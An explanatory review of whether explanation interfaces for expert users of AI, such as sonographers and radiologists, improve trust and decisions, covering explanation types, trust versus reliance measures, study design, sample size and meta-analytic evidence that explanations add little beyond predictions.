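# Explanation interfaces for expert users of AI, and whether more explanation improves trust

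## Explanations, expert users and trust

An explanation interface is the part of an AI system that shows users why the system produced a given output and how they can question it. The research field, called explainable AI (XAI), mostly studies systems whose inner workings nobody can interpret directly, such as deep neural networks. Many of the intended users, such as radiologists, nurse schedulers and security analysts, are experts in something other than AI. Many people believe that the more a system explains, the more these users will trust it and the better they will decide.

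A sonographer estimating the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head would ordinarily measure the head's circumference and look the figure up on a growth chart. Without that measurement, she might have only the image and an AI system's estimate of 28 to 30 weeks, with an explanation attached. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, put ten clinicians in England, nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar, in roughly this position.

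### What she might see on the screen

The system in that study explains by example. It stores small parts of its training images, computes how closely regions of the new scan resemble them, and weights those similarities to estimate the fetus's age. The sonographer sees the stored parts that most influenced the estimate next to the matching regions of her scan. In effect, the explanation is that this fetus looks like a 30-week fetus from the training set. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024) describes the usual, simpler method, which is to search the training data for the most similar cases with the same label.

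A feature attribution scores how much each input, or each region of an image, contributed to the output. For scans it is usually a heatmap, which the software makes by calculating how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2021) describes two popular methods for other kinds of data. LIME fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs on slightly altered copies of the case, and uses the formula's weights as the scores. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. A known weakness of heatmaps is that they show where in the image the model was sensitive, but viewers have to guess what feature it responded to there.

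A counterfactual explanation shows a change to the input that would have led the model to a different output. An algorithm searches for the smallest such change. Our sonographer might see a second image of the same head, altered just enough for the model to output 32 weeks. Generating this image requires a generative model, and Nicolson and colleagues warn that there are few guarantees that such a model's output will be clinically plausible.

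A written rationale gives the reasons in prose, and a language model now usually writes it. Ehsan and Riedl (2020), in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, built an earlier version by recording 60 people as they explained their moves in the arcade game *Frogger*, then training a translation network to turn an AI player's situation and move into similar sentences. The network describes each move as if a person had made it while thinking aloud. Anyone can read the result, but it may not match what happened inside the system. Ehsan and Riedl accepted that loss of faithfulness (how truly an explanation describes what the system did) in return for speed.

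Finally, the screen may show a probability, such as 90%. In a system that sorts cases into classes, this is normally the score for the class it picked. Ma points out that this number does not explain how or why the system reached its answer, though it may help a user decide whether to rely on it. For that, the system must be calibrated, meaning that answers marked 90% are right about nine times in ten. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026), a review of systems that identify which view of the fetus a scan shows, found that calibration error doubled when the scans differed from the training data. Ultrasound scans vary greatly with the make of the machine, the probe and the mother's build, so a score of 90% at one clinic may not mean the same at another.

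All of these explanations are local, meaning that they concern one output, in this case the age of this fetus. A global explanation describes how the system behaves in general. It might be a small decision tree trained to imitate the full model, a set of typical cases with the model's answers, or a plain account of how accurate the model is at different stages of pregnancy. Liao and Varshney give the example of a doctor who wants an overview when first introduced to a system and the reasoning behind a particular output when treating a patient. Whether an explanation is local or global also affects which mistakes a user can find. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of radiologists who judged how far a cancer had spread, one explanation format let them verify individual lesions and catch local errors, but did not let them evaluate the system's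 logic for classifying cases.

### Expertise in the domain and expertise in AI

An "expert user" here means someone trained in the domain of the decision, such as a sonographer, who knows fetal anatomy but may know nothing about neural networks. None of the participants in Nicolson and colleagues' study reported having used heatmaps to analyse images before. An engineer who builds neural networks is likely to understand the heatmap but not the ultrasound.

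Research on AI advice has mostly recruited novices. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed AI advice when they should, and 20 of them used novices. It is doubtful how much of this research applies to professionals, because they have expertise that novices lack.

Expert users can check the content of an explanation. One participant in the ultrasound study objected that the system had highlighted a part of the skull where artefact and reverberation make the image unreadable to the naked eye, but added that the algorithm might be able to read it. A lay person would not have known that this part of the image was unreadable.

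Professionals also have their own established methods. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) follows clinicians who assessed infants for cerebral palsy with an AI system. The system gave one infant a risk of 76%, but the clinicians thought the risk was low. One of them returned to the case and assessed the infant's movements separately, and the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to monitor the infant more closely. The clinician could usefully respond to a surprising output by running a second test, which people hired for online experiments cannot do.

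The clinicians in the cerebral palsy study said they felt responsible for whether the system's predictions were correct. They wanted to know which patterns the system had identified so that they could make up their own minds, but they did not demand detailed explanations.

Professionals are not necessarily experts at every task. Sonographers date a pregnancy by measuring, and nobody trains to do it by eye, so Nicolson and colleagues concede that no experts exist for the exact task they studied. Students are also a doubtful substitute for experts. *Describe or Direct?* tested explanations on medical imaging students solving rostering problems, and leaves to further research whether the results hold for experienced clinicians.

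### Trust and reliance

Researchers who study automation distinguish trust from reliance, though the two are much the same in everyday speech. Trust is an attitude, the sonographer's expectation that the system will help her when she is uncertain and stands to lose something by being wrong. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, in this case whether she moves her estimate towards the system's and how far.

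The review *Trust in automation* (2004) argues that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for people to understand completely. More recent work emphasizes how often people's reliance on a system doesn't match their trust in it. Raees and Papangelis note that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it much, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people accept an AI's advice despite reservations about the system.

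A hospital should want appropriate reliance, which means following the advice when it is right, or at least better than one's own judgement, and rejecting it otherwise. Suppose a fetus is 30 weeks old, the sonographer estimates 27 weeks and the system estimates 29. She should move towards the system's estimate, and staying at 27 would be under-reliance. For a second fetus, also 30 weeks old, suppose she estimates 31 and the system 34. She should keep her estimate, and moving towards the system's would be over-reliance. She does not know the true age in either case, and the best argument for giving her an explanation is that it might help her tell which kind of case she is facing.

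An explanation might also increase trust while making the user less accurate. Suppose the second scan comes with a stated probability of 95% and a tidy heatmap over the skull. The sonographer finds this reassuring, reports more trust on the questionnaire and changes her answer from 31 weeks to 34. Her error grows from one week to four, but in a study that measured only trust, the explanation would count as a success.

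In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian and Bayrak, 2025), 28 healthcare professionals diagnosed breast cancer with AI support. High confidence scores from the system substantially raised their trust and led them to over-rely on it, and their diagnoses became less accurate. When the scores were low, they trusted and agreed with the system less and took longer over each diagnosis. These results concern stated confidence, which is only one of the things an interface can show, but they show that trust can rise while decisions get worse.

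Counting how often users agree with the system does not avoid the problem. If the system is very accurate, a user who accepts everything will score well. Raees and Papangelis regard this as compliance, because the user has not distinguished good advice from bad. Agreement may also make people less careful. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier work in which people who agreed with an AI's conclusion scrutinised its reasoning less. For example, a sonographer whose estimate is wrong in the same direction as the system's has little reason to inspect the heatmap.

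### From MYCIN to the human-centred turn

The hope that explanation will win over experts is about fifty years old. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on infections and antibiotics, used several hundred hand-written if-then rules. Its explanations began as a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter by the MYCIN group, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the rule in use as code in the programming language LISP, and the group then realised that an English version would also be useful to physicians.

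*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes MYCIN's explanation system. When MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY. The program then printed its current goal (determining the category of the organism), the facts it had already established (the gram stain, the shape, the response to oxygen), and the rule that made the question relevant. Typing WHY again moved one step up the chain of goals, and typing HOW moved down it to the evidence for a particular fact. Because MYCIN actually ran on these rules, printing them gave a fair account of how it worked.

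The MYCIN group surveyed 200 physicians and found that they considered good explanation the most important requirement for an acceptable system. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review by Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) for the US defence research agency DARPA, cites a ranking of 15 desired abilities in which explaining decisions came first and never making an incorrect diagnosis came fourteenth.

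MYCIN's explanations still fell short because the program could not justify its rules. One rule held that if a patient has an infection and lives in the San Joaquin Valley, the infection may be fungal. The program could print the rule, but it had no model of why living there mattered. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* attributes this to the rules themselves, which compress a deeper knowledge of disease and can only be justified by that knowledge. There were also practical obstacles, since a consultation took 20 minutes and the wards had no computer terminals.

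There was then little research on explanation from the early 1990s to the early 2010s, a period that Mueller and colleagues call the "explainability winter". Research revived with deep learning, whose developers often could not tell why their own systems worked, so much of the new work was aimed at other researchers. Liao and Varshney similarly say that the developers of the resulting algorithms either had no particular setting in mind or meant them chiefly for people inspecting models. A heatmap that helps an engineer notice a faulty training set can therefore be shown to a sonographer without anyone asking whether it is useful to her.

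Around 2020, several researchers began to ask what different users need from an explanation. Ehsan and Riedl argued that discussions of explainable AI leave open the question "explainable to whom?", and that the answer determines what an explanation has to contain. The engineer of a self-driving car, for example, needs a different explanation from its passenger. For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers who worked on AI products and compiled a bank of questions that users ask. Some were about the reasons for a particular output, and others were about the training data, the system's accuracy or what to do with the result. Few of the explanation algorithms developed in the 2010s could help answer this second group of questions.

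### The chain of assumptions

Most explanation interfaces rest on the belief that more explanation gives users more understanding, which increases their trust and leads to better decisions. The MYCIN group held a version of the first two steps, reasoning that users who understood how the program handled a few test cases, and found the process reasonable, would be more likely to trust it on new ones. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) proposed a more careful version as a hypothesis, that good explanations help users form a good mental model (their own picture of how the system works), which in turn helps them trust the system appropriately and perform well. The popular form of the belief drops "good" and "appropriately", which are both important qualifiers.

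More explanation does not always bring more understanding, because a person can see every detail of a model and still not understand it. In the ultrasound study, several clinicians found the comparisons with stored images confusing, and one could not see why some of the comparisons were with fetuses of quite different ages from the one on the screen.

Better understanding does not reliably lead to more trust either. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, a systematic review from 2024, covered seven studies in medical imaging. Four found that explanations were associated with higher trust, two found little or no effect, and one was unclear. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) reported in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* that higher levels of explanation did not always improve trust or diagnosis among 28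 clinicians. Nicolson and colleagues (2025) found that explanations had no significant effect on trust. Trust can also arise without these explanations. One of their participants said that if the algorithm had been proved accurate, that was all the explanation needed.

Trust improves decisions only to the extent that it rises and falls with the quality of the advice, which it did not do in the breast cancer experiment. A drop in trust can be useful. If a sonographer sees that the system has matched the back of one skull to the front of another and goes back to measuring, she understands the system better and trusts it less, and her estimate is probably better as a result.

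## Measuring whether an explanation helped

A team that designs its interface before choosing a measure tends to measure whatever the interface does well. For example, it might build an attractive heatmap and then ask users whether they liked it. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) recommend starting with the decision the user has to make. The team writes down the actions open to the user, what she doesn't know when she acts, how likely each possibility is, and how good or bad each outcome would be. In their example, a physician considers a biopsy without knowing whether the patient has the disease. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, an unnecessary biopsy scores 0, and not doing a biopsy scores something in between.

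The team can then estimate how much anyone could gain. Guo and colleagues compare two ideal reasoners, one who knows only how common the disease is and one who uses everything relevant in the patient's data. On the biopsy decision, using a large collection of chest X-rays, the second scored about 0.12 higher, or roughly a quarter more. If the gap had been close to zero, there would have been little reason to expect any explanation to improve the decision.

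They also prove that an ideal reasoner who already has the case and the output learns nothing from an explanation, because software computes the explanation from those two things. Explanations can only help because real people overlook things in the case or draw the wrong conclusion from them. It therefore makes sense to have some users do the task without explanations first, to find out what they overlook before designing one.

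Guo and colleagues applied this reasoning in retrospect to two older experiments with lay people. In one, people were bad at spotting fake hotel reviews unaided, and explanations raised their accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations added almost no information to people's own judgements, and accuracy hardly changed. Researchers could have predicted both results from a pilot without explanations.

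### What users report

The most common trust questionnaire is more than twenty years old and comes from research on automation. It has twelve statements, seven about trust and five about distrust. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 1,485 people recruited online, who watched videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car behaving well or badly. The scores separated good behaviour from bad. On a seven-point scale, mean trust in the chatbot was 4.57 when it behaved well and 2.00 when it behaved badly.

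However, the answers about trust and distrust did not fit a single scale, so Scharowski and colleagues recommend scoring them separately and never adding the two scores together. A middling total might come from someone who has seen the system fail or from someone who has barely seen it work. The researchers concede that the negative wording of the distrust statements may partly explain why the answers did not fit one scale.

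Even a well-scored questionnaire predicts behaviour only weakly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they would rely on the AI followed its advice more often, but their questionnaire scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they did so. Reported trust and behaviour can also diverge when a team changes only the workflow.

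A questionnaire alone cannot show whether the system deserved users' trust. Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, gave 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students a trust scale and called the result "trust calibration". Measuring calibration would require comparing each user's trust with how well the system performed.

Users' confidence can be similarly misleading. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 master's students answered visual puzzles alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed after the AI's answer (from 3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. A team that measured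 only confidence would have wrongly concluded that the explanation helped and the AI's answer did not. Confidence is more useful when the team checks, case by case, whether users are more confident when they are right.

Another shortcut is to ask users to predict what the system will output, on the theory that this shows they understand the system. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, warned against relying on such stand-in tasks or on ratings. Ratings do sometimes match accuracy. In a later experiment by Cohen and colleagues on logic questions, the format that students rated highest also gave the best accuracy. But researchers can't know whether the two match without measuring accuracy as well.

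### What users do

The agreement rate is the share of correct AI outputs that the user accepts, and error recovery is the share of wrong outputs that the user replaces with the right answer. They have to be read together, since a user who accepts everything has perfect agreement and no recovery. Rejecting a wrong output does not count as recovery if the user's replacement is also wrong, as when a radiologist rejects a wrong diagnosis and substitutes another wrong one.

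The names of these measures vary from paper to paper. The "agreement fraction" that Raees and Papangelis found in 8 of the 22 studies they reviewed counts every case in which the user agreed with the AI, whether or not the AI was right. They found final accuracy in 16 of the studies. This result matters most to a patient, but it doesn't show how the user arrived at it.

If users answer once before seeing the advice and once after, a team can measure how much the advice moved them. The switch fraction is the share of cases in which they changed their answer to match the AI's. For numerical estimates, such as the age of a fetus, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

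weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A value of 0 means the user ignored the advice, 1 means she adopted it, and 0.5 means she moved halfway towards it. A value below 0 means she moved away from the advice, and a value above 1 means she overshot it. The formula becomes unreliable when the initial estimate is close to the advice. If a sonographer estimates 30 weeks, the system estimates 30.2 and she settles on 31, her weight of advice is 5. Nicolson and colleagues therefore left out cases in which the initial estimate and the advice were less than a week apart.

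*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) says that switching and weight of advice describe how much people rely on AI, and that appropriate reliance is harder to measure. The two 30-week fetuses from the previous section show why. If the sonographer moves halfway from her estimate to the system's, her weight of advice is 0.5 in both cases. But her error falls from three weeks to two when she estimated 27 weeks and the system 29, and grows from one week to two and a half when she estimated 31 and the system 34.

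Nicolson and colleagues proposed a measure that takes the fetus's true age into account. Under this measure, a clinician relied on the system if her estimate moved closer to the system's, and her reliance was appropriate if the system's estimate was more accurate than her first one. This avoids having to decide how many days off an estimate must be to count as wrong. But, as they acknowledge, the measure ignores whether her estimate improved. Suppose the fetus is 30 weeks old, she estimates 31, the system estimates 28, and she changes her estimate to 30. Her new estimate is exactly right, but the change counts as over-reliance because the system's estimate was less accurate than her first one.

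For decisions between categories, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two ratios:

relative AI reliance = cases where the user moved to right advice after a wrong first answer / all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance = cases where the user kept a right first answer against wrong advice / all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

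Requiring a first answer lets researchers exclude coincidental agreement. A radiologist who would have said "malignant" anyway has not relied on a system that also outputs "malignant", but her answer would count towards the agreement rate.

Schemmer and colleagues used the ratios in a study of 200 crowd workers who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Half saw only the AI's answer, and the others also saw the words that had influenced it. The explanations raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, while relative self-reliance stayed about the same (71.9% and 69.5%). Mean trust was 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them, so the improvement would not have shown up in a trust questionnaire.

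The ratios can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples were more likely to accept right advice than people who saw feature attributions, but less likely to resist wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reported that written explanations raised appropriate reliance overall by 2 to 4 percentage points but did not help participants override wrong advice, which they did in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them.

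These ratios leave out every case in which the user and the AI first gave the same answer, a weakness that matters especially for experts. A strange-looking heatmap can prompt a radiologist to look again and correct a mistake she shared with the AI, or a bad explanation can lead her to abandon a correct answer they shared. Schemmer and colleagues reasonably exclude such cases because they don't regard them as reliance, but a hospital would want to count them.

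The ratios also use few cases. Suppose a radiologist and an AI are each right 85% of the time and their errors are unrelated. In 100 cases, there will be only about 13 in which she is wrong and the AI is right, and about 13 in which she is right and the AI is wrong.

### Two interfaces with the same score

A hypothetical AI is right in 80 of 100 cases and has two interfaces. With interface A, users accept 90% of the right advice and recover from 20% of the errors. With interface B, they accept 80% and recover from 60%.

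| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, out of 80 | 72 | 64 |
| Wrong advice corrected, out of 20 | 4 | 12 |
| Correct decisions out of 100 | 76 | 76 |
| Correct decisions if the AI is right in only 60 | 54 + 8 = 62 | 48 + 24 = 72 |

The calculation is:

accuracy = AI accuracy × agreement rate + (1 − AI accuracy) × error recovery

Which interface is better depends on the AI's accuracy. At 80%, users of both interfaces get the same number of cases right, so a study that reported only users' accuracy would find no difference. If the hospital bought a new scanner and the AI's accuracy fell to 60%, B's users would get ten more cases right than A's. If the AI improved to 95%, A's users would get about 87 right and B's would get 79.

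All this assumes that users behave the same way when the AI changes, but they may not. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, cite evidence that people over-rely on good automation and under-rely on poor automation. A's users might become warier as errors mount, if they notice them.

Schoeffer and colleagues also offer a way to see how differently the two groups reached 76 correct decisions. Suppose the decisions are yes-or-no, so anyone who doesn't correct a wrong answer has accepted it. A's users then follow the AI in 88 cases and B's in 72. If they chose those cases at random, A's users would get about 73 right and B's about 63. So A's users do only 3 cases better than random, and B's do 13 better. An earlier paper, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), similarly separates losses due to following the AI too often or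 too rarely from losses due to failing to tell when to follow it.

Users might well report more trust in A, since they disagree with it less. Each group gets 24 cases wrong, but A's users accept wrong advice in 16 of them and B's users in 8. If accepting a wrong all-clear means missing a tumour, and rejecting a correct one only means another scan, B is the better interface even at 80%. Guo and colleagues therefore want the value of each outcome settled at the start.

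Both groups in the table score 76, but the AI alone would have scored 80. The hospital would therefore get more cases right by removing the human from the decision, whichever interface the human used. It may have good reasons not to, such as legal responsibility or the kinds of error involved. But readers can't see this problem unless the test results include the accuracy of the AI alone.

### Setting up the test

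The test should involve the people who will use the system, doing their own work. In about half of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, researchers acknowledged the limits of using lay people or tasks outside their participants' expertise. For a radiology interface, the participants should be radiologists reading the kinds of scans they normally read, with the other information they would normally have, such as the patient's history. Someone also needs to establish the right answers independently of the AI, for example from biopsies. In Rajhans's study, two senior analysts checked the answers in advance.

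One group should see the AI's output without any explanation, because comparing an explanation with no AI at all credits the explanation with any benefit from the prediction. When Cohen and colleagues gave hard visual puzzles to 100 students, those without AI got 24.6% right. The groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant difference between those who saw only the AI's answer and those who also saw a written rationale, a heatmap or probabilities. If the study had compared these groups only with the unaided students, every type of explanation would have seemed to help. Rajhans compared four kinds of explanatory display without a prediction-only condition, so the results can rank the displays but cannot show that any of them was better than a recommendation alone.

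It is useful to add a group that sees a meaningless explanation to an experiment on whether explanations help. In the experiment on fake hotel reviews, heatmaps that highlighted random words raised accuracy by 7 points, compared with 10 for real heatmaps, and the margins of error overlapped. Much of the gain apparently had little to do with which words the heatmaps highlighted.

The advice must sometimes be wrong, at a rate the researchers know. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a session of 40 ordinary cases contains about two errors, far too few to measure how well users recover from them. Cohen and colleagues fixed the rate by choosing puzzles so that each student saw six right answers and four wrong ones from the AI. They did not alter the AI's outputs, which is better than inventing errors, because an invented error comes with an invented explanation. Schemmer and colleagues used a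 classifier that was 86% accurate and picked reviews so that it was wrong on half of them.

The drawback is that the AI in the study fails more often than the real one, which may make participants suspicious. Researchers can partly correct for the higher failure rate by reporting agreement and recovery separately, then putting the AI's real accuracy into the formula above. What participants hear about the AI beforehand also matters, so every group should hear the same thing.

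Participants should record their own answer before they see any advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review. But Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions don't begin with an independent judgement, and that people may cling to an answer once they have given it. A team whose product shows the AI's output immediately could collect the unaided answers in an earlier session, or run an extra group that sees the advice from the start and check whether that group behaves differently.

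Finally, studies should report each person's results as well as the average. In the ultrasound study, explanations helped some clinicians and hindered others, but the average did not show this. But measuring individual results reliably takes many cases per person. With four wrong answers per student, a student's error recovery can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Even with 20 wrong answers, a measured recovery of 60% has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way.

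### The same people or separate groups

In a staged design, each person works without AI, then with its predictions, then with both predictions and explanations. This suits studies of professionals, who are scarce and expensive, because each person serves as their own comparison, and a sonographer who is unusually good or cautious is so at every stage.

However, the stages come in a fixed order, and people get better with practice. Nicolson and colleagues had clinicians assess 65 images at each of three stages, at least a day apart, and showed explanations only in the third. They suggest that some participants may have been more confident at the end because it was their third attempt. An improvement at the last stage could come from the explanations, from practice, or from familiarity with the AI. Adding a group that repeats the prediction-only stage instead of seeing explanations would separate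 the effect of the explanations from the other two.

Cohen and colleagues showed 27 students the AI's answer and then the explanation for each puzzle before moving on to the next. This gives students less chance to improve through practice between stages. But students have already answered twice before they see the explanation, and may not want to change their minds again. If the real interface shows the prediction and explanation together, this design tests something slightly different.

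Researchers can vary the order when they compare several formats. Rajhans rotated four displays so that each came first, second, third and last equally often, with four security alerts per display. Rotation spreads the effects of practice evenly, but people still carry over what they learned from earlier displays. An analyst who has learned from a counterfactual which addresses look suspicious will still know this when she gets to the plain probability bar. In Cohen and colleagues' study of 27 students, those who began with written rationales got 43.1% right early on, against 20.0% for those who began with heatmaps. The researchers draw no strong conclusion from so small a sample, but a gap that size is reason to check for order effects.

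Separate groups avoid all of this, since nobody sees more than one interface. But if the better radiologists happen to land in the explanation group, the explanation can seem to help even when it doesn't. With random assignment, this imbalance becomes less likely as the groups get larger.

### How many people a test needs

Researchers usually express the gap between two groups as a standardised difference, written d, which is the difference between the averages divided by the spread among individuals. If radiologists' accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points around the mean, a gain of 5 points is a d of 0.5. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

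n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a d of 0.5 takes 15.7 / 0.25, or about 63 people per group. In pooled studies, the average gain from explanations over prediction-only support was only about 0.09, and Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, also found a small gain. Detecting a d of 0.09 takes 15.7 / 0.0081, or about 1,940 people per group.

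Few studies of professionals come close to this. A study with two groups of ten has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if d is about 1.3, which is very large. With groups of 20, d must be about 0.9. Cohen and colleagues had 20 students per group and had not calculated beforehand how many they needed. In their puzzle experiment, students recovered from 37.5% of errors when they saw probabilities and 16.2% when they saw written rationales, but the differences between the formats fell just short of statistical significance.

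Staged designs need fewer people because they cancel out the stable differences between participants. If each person's scores at two stages correlate at 0.7, the total number needed is about 30% of the number needed in each group of a two-group comparison. A study of ten professionals could then detect an effect of around d = 0.8, and a study of twenty could detect around d = 0.5. Detecting d = 0.09 would still take nearly 600. Giving each radiologist more cases reduces the noise in individual scores, but it doesn't increase the number of radiologists in the sample.

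When a study of ten or twenty professionals finds no significant effect, it rules out very little. It doesn't show that the explanation was useless, and certainly not that it was harmless. Significant results from small studies also deserve suspicion. With ten people per group, a difference must reach about 0.94 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect were 0.09, any study that found a significant effect would overstate its size at least tenfold.

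Small studies can still reveal that users misread a display, that a few people perform much worse with it, or that nobody looks at it. A team with access to only fifteen specialists would do well to give each of them many cases, analyse each person's results separately, and publish the data so that others can pool it.

### Signs of failure, and what to log after release

The clearest bad sign is that trust rises while error recovery falls, which means the explanation is persuading people rather than informing them. A milder sign is that confidence rises while accuracy stays flat. If random highlights work as well as real ones, users are probably responding to the presence of an explanation and paying little attention to its content.

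The team should record which explanations and predictions each user opens, because an average over all users would mix people who read the explanation with people who never saw it. In Rajhans's study, 42% of participants said they glanced at the confidence display but rarely inspected its details. Users may also stop looking at both the explanation and the advice. One clinician in the ultrasound study lost interest and stopped revealing the system's predictions.

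Conversely, an explanation can take attention away from the case. A radiologist may spend time working out what a heatmap means and look less at the rest of the scan. Researchers can check for this by recording how long she spends on each, and by including cases with a second abnormality that the AI doesn't mention. If she finds fewer of those with the explanation than without it, her attention has moved. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found that people who used the AI's explanations in their decisions tended to report relying on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on it less. This is only a correlation, but it's a reason to log use of the explanation and use of the evidence separately.

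After release, the system should store the AI's output, its stated probability, the model version and the explanation shown for each case. It should also store whether the user opened the explanation, how long she spent on it, and her final decision. Rajhans logged clicks, viewing time and changes of mind, and suggests keeping such records for audits, for example to show that an analyst had looked at a counterfactual before suppressing an alert. Participants reversed their first judgement in 23% of cases with the most elaborate display, but that figure does not show how many reversals corrected a wrong answer.

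Knowing that requires someone to add the true outcome when it arrives, which may be months later. Often it arrives only for some patients. In the biopsy example, the hospital learns whether the disease was present only if the physician does the biopsy. The cases most likely to be missing are those in which the AI wrongly gave the all-clear and the physician agreed, which a measure of error recovery should include. A hospital can reduce this gap by having independent experts review a random sample of all cases, including those where the physician and the AI agreed.

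It could also keep the test running on a small scale. In a random few per cent of cases, the system could withhold the explanation, to keep a prediction-only comparison, or ask for the user's answer before showing the AI's. Evidence would still build up slowly. If the AI is right 95% of the time, 1,000 checked cases contain about 50 errors. That is enough to detect a fall in error recovery from 60% to 20%, but a fall from 60% to 50% would be too small to distinguish from chance.

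## What explanations add on average

A design team has to decide whether to explain an AI's output at all before it chooses between a heatmap and a counterfactual. An interface that shows only the prediction is cheaper to build and quicker to read. Some organisations need explanations for transparency or accountability, but the usual hope is that explanations will also improve decisions. Researchers have now run enough experiments to estimate the size of that improvement.

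Haag pooled 33 experiments from 27 articles. In each, some people made right-or-wrong judgements with the help of an AI's predictions and explanations, while others had predictions alone or no support. People with explained predictions outperformed people with no support by 0.52 standard deviations (4,589 participants), but outperformed people with predictions alone by only 0.09 standard deviations (7,706 participants).

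As in the previous section, these are standardised differences, which put very different tasks on one scale. If people's accuracy again varies by about 10 percentage points around the mean, the difference of 0.52 from no support is a gain of about 5 points, and the difference of 0.09 from predictions alone is a gain of less than 1. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person with explained predictions would do better than the person with no support about 64% of the time, and better than the person with predictions alone about 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Most of the benefit of explained AI therefore comes from the AI's predictions.

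| Experiments | Gain over prediction-only support | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns about bias | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Example-based explanation | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual explanation | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

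Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in its design or reporting distorted the result. Some researchers, for example, did not describe how they had assigned people to groups, and some left more than a tenth of the participants out of the analysis. Explanations seemed to help more in experiments with a higher risk of bias. The gain was 0.28 in the high-risk experiments, though this figure is rough because there were only four of them. Without those four, the overall gain falls to 0.07 and its confidence interval includes zero.

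The comparison with no support does not show the same pattern. The gain was 0.62 in experiments with a low risk of bias and 0.37 in those with some concerns, and this difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence that predictions help people is much stronger than the evidence that explanations do.

Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation. Feature attribution was the only type with a significant gain, but that is a poor reason to choose it, because the estimates for the other two types are too imprecise to show whether either is better or worse than feature attribution.

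### How much the results vary

An average can hide large differences between studies, which statisticians call heterogeneity. The usual measure, I², is the percentage of the variation in results that is not due to chance in sampling participants. In Haag's analysis, I² was 86% for the comparison with no support and 50% for the comparison with predictions alone.

A prediction interval gives the range in which the true effect of a new, similar study would probably fall, so it shows how far apart the true effects are, which I² does not. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) calculated one in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, using an earlier and much smaller set of nine articles. Their average gain over predictions alone was 0.07, close to Haag's, but the prediction interval ran from −0.59 to 0.74. With the same spread of 10 points, a team adding explanations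 to a new system could expect anything from a loss of about six points to a gain of about seven.

Haag's larger collection looks more consistent. When Haag removed the five most extreme of the 68 comparisons with predictions alone, I² fell to 15% and the average gain was 0.10. But removing extreme results is bound to make the rest look more alike, and a designer would particularly want to know what happened in those five comparisons.

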